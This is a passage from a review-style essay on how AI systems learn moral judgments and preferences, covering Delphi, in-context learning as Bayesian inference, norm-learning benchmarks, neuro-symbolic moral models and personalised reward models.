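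A structured model would avoid some of these errors, because it gives the same verdict to any two descriptions of torturing a cat that have the same features. But this consistency depends on whoever turns the descriptions into features recognising that "in secret" and "if others don't see it" mean the same thing. A program that did this from raw text could make the same mistake as Delphi. Delphi's failures show that a model can have good average accuracy and still depend on surface cues, but they aren't evidence that a structured system reading the same sentences would have done better.

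The case for an explicit principle is clearer for equal rights. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall and 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as factual claims. But it still denied some rights to homeless people and to people from North Korea. A model with the principle that everyone has these rights would give the same answer for every group, without needing examples about any of them.

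#### The argument over principles

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from verdicts. First, abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Second, researchers have to rely on their own moral views to write down principles, but can rely on them less if they collect many people's judgments.

Weights can settle conflicts between rules, but only after someone has recognised which rules apply. The criticism about researchers' own views is a fair one for every structured model discussed so far, since the modeller chose its principles. But choosing examples involves similar decisions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. It adds that Delphi's data mix moral judgments with other kinds of advice, such as not drinking soy milk if allergic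 to soy, and with religious rules, such as Mormons' avoidance of coffee. The workers who supplied the judgments were also mostly educated, white and American, so their shared assumptions affect the verdicts much as a modeller's assumptions affect a list of principles.

A list of principles has the advantage that critics can read it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) had to use standard ethics questionnaires, like those psychologists give people, to find out what Delphi had learned. Kemp's group also raised the difficulty of finding out what earlier networks had learned.

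Delphi's developers now favour combining the approaches. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed finding moral principles in the pattern of people's considered judgments, and later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments. As a first step, they trained a version called Delphi+ on a further 200,000 answers to questions from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This cut the rate of denied rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The added data were still verdicts, so Delphi+ used the same method with better-targeted data. The 2025 paper includes two studies of hybrid systems, in which explicit principles guide a model that has learned from judgments.

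Some researchers have tried to derive the principles themselves from cases. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes GenEth, a 2014 system that uses logic to induce general principles from dilemmas people have already solved. Its designers still had to supply the vocabulary of features and duties. Agrawal's method leaves more of the search to a flexible model but relies on people to interpret the result.

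### Transfer to other kinds of moral question

Delphi's developers also tested whether what it had learned was useful for other moral tasks. They used ETHICS, a set of five tests for language models. In one, the model judges which of two situations is better for someone's well-being. Three others cover what people deserve, what duties they have and which character traits they show. The fifth uses everyday scenarios. Delphi's training data included the short scenarios from this fifth test, but not the long ones or any of the other four tests.

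The researchers used 100 examples from each test to train Delphi and two models that had not been trained on the Norm Bank. T5-11B is the underlying language model, and UNICORN is T5-11B after training on commonsense questions.

| Test | T5-11B | UNICORN | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 33.9% | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| Duties | 16.9% | 24.7% | 49.6% |
| Character traits | 1.6% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Well-being | 82.8% | 80.3% | 84.9% |
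| Long everyday scenarios | 69.9% | 72.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first three rows look low because a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a group of four or five related ones correctly. If its errors were independent, Delphi's 49.6% on duties would correspond to answering about 84% of single questions correctly, compared with 64% for the plain language model, T5-11B. Training on everyday verdicts therefore helped a great deal with duties but hardly at all with well-being.

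This is evidence that a system trained on verdicts can learn something that transfers, rather than only memorising. But the tests were not wholly new to Delphi. It saw 100 examples of each, and the long everyday scenarios came from Reddit, as did some of its training data. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare Delphi with a model based on principles, so the experiment cannot show which approach transfers better.

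Sivill applied a structured model to several kinds of dilemma but did not compare it with a flexible one. Agrawal's studies include both kinds of model but only cover dilemmas involving cars and pedestrians. None of these studies trains both kinds of model on one kind of situation and tests them on another.

Such a test could estimate each person's weights from car dilemmas and then predict the same person's choices about kidneys. A structured model could carry over the person's weight on age, but it would have no weight for time on the waiting list and would have to use a prior. The prediction could also fail because of the people rather than the model. If somebody favours the young on the road but ignores age in the hospital, no general weight on age will predict both choices.

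Finding a suitable competitor is harder. The Moral Machine network cannot take a kidney case as input, because all 42 of its inputs describe a road. A language model can process both kinds of dilemma, but it was probably also trained on text about kidney allocation, so the situation would be new only to the structured learner. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a community with unfamiliar practices, as NormGym does with its arbitrary rules, and giving both learners the same choices from one area of the community's life before testing them on another.

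## Language models as learners of principles from few examples

Like Delphi, general-purpose language models apply background knowledge from text to any new examples. This knowledge serves as a prior, learned from sources such as advice columns, court reports and arguments about nepotism. Structured models also have a prior, but researchers write it by hand.

### A prior absorbed from text

Moral foundations theory, a popular framework in psychology, sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), language models learn from pretraining on text alone to separate these concerns internally, much as human annotators do.

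*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined how the concerns relate inside several models. They were distinct but related. Their arrangement reflected patterns in the training text and showed no sign of the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups. But there were only ten possible ways to split the concerns, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

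A prior of this kind helps with typical people and communities. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared each participant's average error with a language model's error on the same scenarios and found that the models did better. This tests whether a model already knows a group's norm, which a hierarchical learner would have to infer from the group's choices.

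The same prior slows learning about unusual people. Suppose a model's training text has led it to give a probability of 0.95 to theory K, under which an aunt puts family first, and 0.05 to the impartial theory I. This aunt is impartial and helps a stranger instead of her nephew, at the stakes used earlier. After one such choice, an undecided learner's belief in theory I would rise to 0.86, while the model's would rise to 0.24. It would take three such choices to raise the model's belief to 0.92.

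### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

A language model often handles a new case better when the prompt first shows it a few solved examples, even though its parameters have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model implicitly infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share. In their account, its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

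P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts. The second factor is a posterior. If the examples all show someone helping relatives, most of the probability should go to concepts like "a person who puts family first", and the model can then apply that concept to a great-uncle whom the examples never mention.

The model would acquire this ability because training rewards it for predicting the next word. To predict well, it has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can use the examples in a prompt as evidence in the same way. Xie and colleagues show that in-context learning arises when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state generates each word. Real text is far more complicated, so their result explains how the ability could arise but doesn't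 establish that actual language models work this way.

A Bayesian learner who averages over fixed hypotheses cannot expect further data to move her prediction in a particular direction. One way to check a language model is to test whether its predictions share this property. In the marble example with α at 1 and β at 0.5, the chance of black after one black draw is 0.75. It rises to 0.83 if the next marble is black and falls to 0.50 if it is white. Weighted by the probabilities of those draws, her average future prediction is 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.50, which is 0.75 again. A language model whose future predictions averaged 0.80 when its current one was 0.75 would violate Bayes' rule. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the property to address the question in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

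A Bayesian drawing marbles also ignores their order, while a language model processes a prompt word by word and may be sensitive to order. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests that the models behave like Bayesian learners on average but not in each individual case. Someone with only one prompt and a handful of examples depends on the individual case.

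### Inferring a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with an explicit Bayesian learner. The experiment concerns preferences among flights rather than moral values, but the problem has the same form. An assistant watches someone choose, infers the weights behind the choices and predicts the next choice.

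Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A simulated traveller gives each feature one of five weights, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5⁴, or 625, possible combinations of weights, and the study uses all of them except the traveller with no preferences, which leaves 624. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

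The Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 travellers equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. The table shows how often it and some of the other assistants chose correctly.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

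Most of the language models improved little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Llama 3 70B did learn and beat the human participants, but after five rounds it had only reached the accuracy that the Bayesian assistant reached after one.

#### Training on a Bayesian model's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further in two ways. One taught the models to reproduce the correct recommendations, and the other taught them to reproduce the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

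Learning from the Bayesian assistant worked better than learning from the correct answers. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% with the Bayesian training and 61% with the correct answers, Llama 3 8B reached 75% and 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% and 53%.

A model can learn more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. After one round, the evidence does not determine which flight the traveller wants, so the correct answer depends partly on facts the model has no access to. The assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

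The training also transferred to tasks it did not include. On a similar hotel task, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 37% originally, 53% after training on correct flight answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian assistant's flight guesses. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, the three figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The researchers found it difficult to build a Bayesian assistant for the shopping task because the possible preferences are so varied. Training directly on shopping data still gave better results than transfer from flights.

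The model generalised a way of learning from choices to a new kind of situation. It still had to infer each shopper's preferences afresh, and the experiment did not require it to carry one person's preference weights over from flights to hotels.

#### What the training changed

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same models had learned to track beliefs or only to imitate the assistant's behaviour. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, the version trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time, and the original model agreed about as often as chance. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice, as one would expect if its beliefs were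 slightly inaccurate.

The researchers then trained simple statistical readouts to recover the assistant's beliefs about the traveller from the model's internal activity. The readouts worked in the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one, but did not work in the original model. Inserting a different belief into the Bayesian-trained model changed its recommendations somewhat. Transferring that model's encoded beliefs into the other trained version made it agree with the assistant more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained model did. The two versions therefore differed both in the beliefs they encoded and in how they used them.

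This counts against a strong reading of Xie and colleagues' proposal, since pretraining had evidently not given this model a general ability to infer weights from choices. But the model is small and much older than the best current ones, and even in 2025 the larger Llama model learned something without any special training. The task also has no group level. Every combination of weights is equally likely, so the assistant could learn nothing about the next traveller from knowing a hundred others.

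### Inferring a group's norm

More recent models have been tested on norms, and even the strongest struggled with NormGym's arbitrary café rules. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a benchmark from the company Humalike, uses more familiar norms. It puts a language model into a group chat whose other members, played by another language model, follow an unstated rule. In one chat, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, and they mock, ignore or correct a newcomer who offers sympathy.

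Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or apologised 84.3% of the times the group objected to something it had written, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7% of the time. The four open-weight models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models responded more often to a direct rebuke than to mockery.

Jacniacki and Bilski also tested whether the models learned from watching others. For each chat in which a model broke the norm, they counted how many times others had followed it beforehand and how often the model broke it again. More demonstrations went with fewer later violations for the two stronger models, Claude (correlation −0.33) and Gemini (−0.24). The correlations for the other four models were close to zero.

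This is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. If a norm is easy for a model to follow, the model will tend to break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again. The correlation could therefore appear even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations. The scenarios also vary whether the model sees the norm applied before its first chance to break it, so comparing violations with and without that earlier example would be a cleaner test.

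Some of the models' default behaviours were hard to change. Averaged over the six models, compliance was 99.3% when the group used informal names but only 64.3% when it used formal ones. The researchers had included opposite norms so that a model could not do well on all of them by following its defaults. The gap could reflect a strong prior in favour of casual address, but a model could also correctly infer that the group is formal and still use first names.

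Li and colleagues designed NormGym to separate failures to infer a rule from failures to follow it. At each step, the model outputs its best guess at the rule and a confidence level. One comparison condition gives GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, to measure how well it can comply when it has nothing to infer.

Neither benchmark includes an explicit Bayesian learner. One would be fairly easy to build for the group chats, since the researchers generated them from a fixed list of norms, but access to that list would give the learner a large advantage. Both benchmarks concern behaviour that a group enforces, but casual names and arbitrary café rules are very different from how much people value each other's welfare.

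### From text to weights

A structured model needs its cases as numbers, which someone usually has to code by hand. Language models can do this coding instead. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) use GPT-4 to turn a story into values for a few morally relevant features, and a statistical model to predict a judgment from those values.

Take one of their stories, in which a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all his neighbour's windows without permission, and Hank does it. The psychological model for this kind of case has two features, the payment and the cost of undoing the damage. With its constants renamed, it gives the share of people who find the act acceptable as

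p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (payment − k × cost)))

Here k is how many dollars of payment it takes to offset a dollar of damage, and s is how sharply opinion changes. The numbers below are invented to show how the weights are derived from the text.

1. The language model reads the story and returns a payment of 1 and a cost of 3, in thousands of dollars.
2. It reads a second story, identical except that the stranger offers $10,000, and returns 10 and 3.
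3. In a survey, 8% of people accept the first act and 88% accept the second. These shares correspond to log-odds of −2.44 and 1.99.
4. The extra 9 units of payment raised the log-odds by 4.43, so s is about 0.49. The first story then requires 1 − 3k to be about −5, so k is about 2.
5. A third story has a stranger paying $5,000 for the destruction of a flower bed that costs $1,000 to replant. The model predicts that 81% of people will accept it.

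In this imaginary survey, opinion is evenly divided when the payment is twice the damage. Given each participant's individual answers, a hierarchical layer could assign each person their own k and estimate how k varies across the group. Kwon and colleagues model the average response, so their model has no such layer.

The meaning of k depends on the language model's estimates, though. If the model always estimated the damage at two thirds of the true figure, the same survey would give a k of 3 and identical predictions. A reader who took that k at face value would overestimate how strongly people protect property.

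#### How well the combination predicts

Kwon and colleagues tested three versions on 148 stories about breaking a rule. Some stories were about Hank, some were about jumping a queue, and some were about a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool.

| Method | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked for a verdict | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates the features, regression sets the weights | 83.3% | 0.10 |
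| Psychologists choose the features, GPT-4 rates them, regression sets the weights | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| The same, with existing psychological models where available | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People rate the features, with the psychological models | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The combined systems were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone at predicting whether most people would accept an act, but they were much better at predicting how many would. GPT-4 alone tended to give confident answers where people were divided, while the combined systems gave graded ones.

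But the regressions were fitted to human judgments of these stories, and GPT-4 was not. The paper also does not mention holding out any stories for testing. A fairer comparison would use the same human judgments to adjust GPT-4's confidence in its verdicts, which might remove much of the difference.

GPT-4's own choice of features did nearly as well as the psychologists', and the two lists overlapped considerably, which is encouraging for automation. The last row suggests that rating the features is now the weak point. In the stories about Hank, people often overestimated the cost of the damage, while GPT-4's estimates were close to the truth. The psychological models describe people, so they predict better when they are given people's mistaken estimates.

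In a second experiment, the combination had a clear advantage in accuracy. A villager wants to use a powerful new fishing hook, which would be harmless if few people used it but would wipe out the fish if many did. The psychological model compares how well off the village is when nobody uses the hook, U(0), with how well off it would be if everyone interested did, U(n):

p = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + b))

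where τ and b are constants. With GPT-4 supplying the utilities, this model predicted every majority verdict. GPT-4 alone was right half the time, apparently because it ignored how many people wanted the hook. The principle "what if everybody did that?" was supplied by hand here, and it made a large difference to a language model from 2023. Whether it would help a model from 2026, which may apply the principle unprompted, is an open question.

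#### Letting the system find the contexts

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, leave more to the data. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about 300 brief stories, 50 for each of six actions such as stealing or lying to comfort someone. Their system, COMETH, goes through four steps:

- A language model reduces each story to its central action.
- A clustering algorithm groups the stories about each action by how people judged them.
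- The language model lists features that distinguish the groups, such as explicit consent in cases of euthanasia.
- A statistical model learns a weight for each feature, which it uses to assign a new story to a group and predict the majority judgment.

In the paper's example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The features include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". The weighted features give the story a score of 1.02 for one group and 0.74 for the next best, or probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.28. In the first group, 59% of judgments are supportive, which matches the 59% of participants who supported the farmer.

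The prediction is right, but the story doesn't describe the stranger as armed. Unless "armed attacker" refers to the farmer, the language model added a detail that would make the shooting easier to excuse. Listing the features at least makes such an error visible, which a verdict alone would not.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models directly. The 30% figure is suspiciously low, because random guessing among three answers would score 33%. They also found that direct answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, with Llama 3.1 8B ranging from 41% to 64%. With the best wording, that model did about as well as COMETH does on average. The models compared were also fairly small.

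#### Errors in the features

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, measured how reliably Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick detect moral concerns in more than 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the concerns, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models raised a false alarm in 16.1% of the cases where a concern was absent, compared with 10.1% for the annotators.

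No independent record shows which concerns a text expresses, so Skorski and Landowska inferred them with a Bayesian model that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. The error rates they report therefore depend on the model's assumptions.

Such errors affect the weights as well as the predictions. Suppose half of all stories have a feature that changes the share of people who blame the actor by 40 percentage points. With the language models' average error rates, a story flagged as having the feature really has it 83% of the time, and an unflagged story has it 19% of the time. A regression on the flags would therefore estimate the effect at about 26 points. With the average annotator's error rates, the estimate would be only 18 points. Language models would do better than a single human coder here, but the weights would still be too small unless the statistical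 layer accounted for the errors.

A language model can also suggest what else a person could have done, which an observer needs to know to interpret their choice. If the aunt drove her nephew to the station when she could have driven a stranger instead, she may favour relatives, but if her only alternative was staying at home, the drive is not evidence of such a preference. Experimenters normally list the options, but in everyday life an observer has to think of them. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model proposes the alternatives based on the situation and the question the observer wants to answer, and a structured model then does the inference.

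### Reward models that adapt to one person

Companies that train chatbots collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. A standard reward model pools these choices into one scoring function for everybody, even when users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared model has to score the two styles about equally, so it predicts each user's choice no better than chance.

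Fitting a separate model for each user would need far too many comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method called LoRe, which shares part of the structure. User u's score for answer y to prompt x is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ

where e(x, y) is a long list of numbers that represents the answer. Each column of V is a direction in which answers can be better or worse, and all users share these columns. The short list wᵤ contains the user's own weights on them. The probability that a user prefers one answer to another depends on the difference in score, through the same noisy choice rule as in the moral models.

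The columns of V correspond to the principles, and wᵤ corresponds to a person's moral theory. If V has two columns, a new user can be described with two numbers instead of thousands. If V has one column, for formality, and each user's weight on it is +1 or −1, then when two answers differ by 2 units of formality, the model would assign a probability of 0.88 to the style each user prefers.

Sharing V is not yet a hierarchical prior, because it says nothing about which weights are common. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a method for generating images to a user's taste, adds that part. Its weights for user u are

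λᵤ = G + bᵤ, with bᵤ ~ Normal(0, I)

The method learns G, the average across users, and bᵤ is the individual's deviation from it. G is effectively a group norm. The method is especially useful when each user has made only a few comparisons. As in the 2017 moral model, the spread around the norm is fixed in advance, so the method cannot learn that users agree closely about one quality of an image and differ widely about another.

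*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is closer to Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine, which has correlated weights. The paper's method learns from earlier users which preferences go together, then asks a new user questions and updates by Bayes' rule, so an answer about one preference also changes its predictions about others.

#### Learning the principles as well as the weights

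In these methods V itself can come from data, so nobody has to list the principles. That answers one objection to the structured moral models, but the learned columns have no labels. For any invertible matrix R,

V wᵤ = (V R)(R⁻¹ wᵤ)

so the same predictions fit many different sets of columns, each with its own weights. Unless the method adds constraints, a user's weight on the third column means nothing by itself.

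Learning V also requires users whose weights differ. If everyone had the same weights w, their choices would reveal only the combination V w, not the separate columns of V. A learner could then predict people's choices easily, but could not discover which principles people can disagree about. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) makes user diversity central to its theory of when this kind of learning can succeed.

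#### Stating how uncertain the weights are

Most of these methods need only a best guess of a user's weights. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute a full posterior over a user's weights from the user's choices between pairs of answers, and use the posterior mean to blend several specialised language models into one for that user. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

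Intervals with accurate coverage are valuable when data are sparse, because users can see how uncertain the estimates are. But the simulated users followed the same choice rule and prior that the method assumes. Correctly computed Bayesian intervals will then have roughly the stated coverage, so the simulations confirm that the calculation works. The intervals could be wrong much more often for real users who choose carelessly or have unusual values. They are also for the product of the weights and a consistency parameter, since choices alone cannot separate the two.

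All this work concerns people's preferences among answers and images. The same mathematics could represent how much users care about honesty or animal welfare, but whether a system should adapt to each person's moral views is a further question.

### What a hand-built prior still adds

The explicit Bayesian assistant easily outperformed the language models when Qiu and colleagues simulated the travellers. But when 500 real people chose the flights, the language models trained on the assistant's guesses did better than the assistant itself. The original language models predicted these choices well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights and the models' training text reflects that, but they did not improve.

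The assistant was at a disadvantage with real people for two reasons. It assumed that travellers were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. It also assumed that they never choose against their preferences, so a single careless choice could make it rule out their true preferences. A hierarchical learner would avoid both problems by learning from earlier travellers which preferences are common and by allowing for noise. The result therefore shows that a language model can outperform a learner with a poor hand-built prior, but not how a learner with a good one would do.

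None of these studies compares how well a current language model and a hierarchical model predict a person's moral choices from a few of that person's other choices. The evidence suggests that hand-built structure is most likely to improve accuracy where the prior learned from text is misleading or uninformative, as with the 624 equally likely travellers, or where a judgment depends on a calculation, as with the fishing hook. For ordinary stories about ordinary rules, Kwon and colleagues found that such structure gave no gain in accuracy over GPT-4, and language models have improved a lot since then.

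The explicit model is also useful for training language models. Those trained to imitate it could then apply what they learned to shopping, where an explicit model was hard to write.

Using explicit ratings of what a person values may not make predictions less accurate. Qiu and colleagues asked language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much simulated travellers cared about price and the other features, then used the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to calculate recommendations from these ratings. This was generally more accurate than asking the models for recommendations directly. Models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses also gave better ratings than models trained on correct answers. A moral version could ask a model to rate how much a person values relatives, friends and strangers, let that person correct the ratings, and then use them to predict what the person would do.
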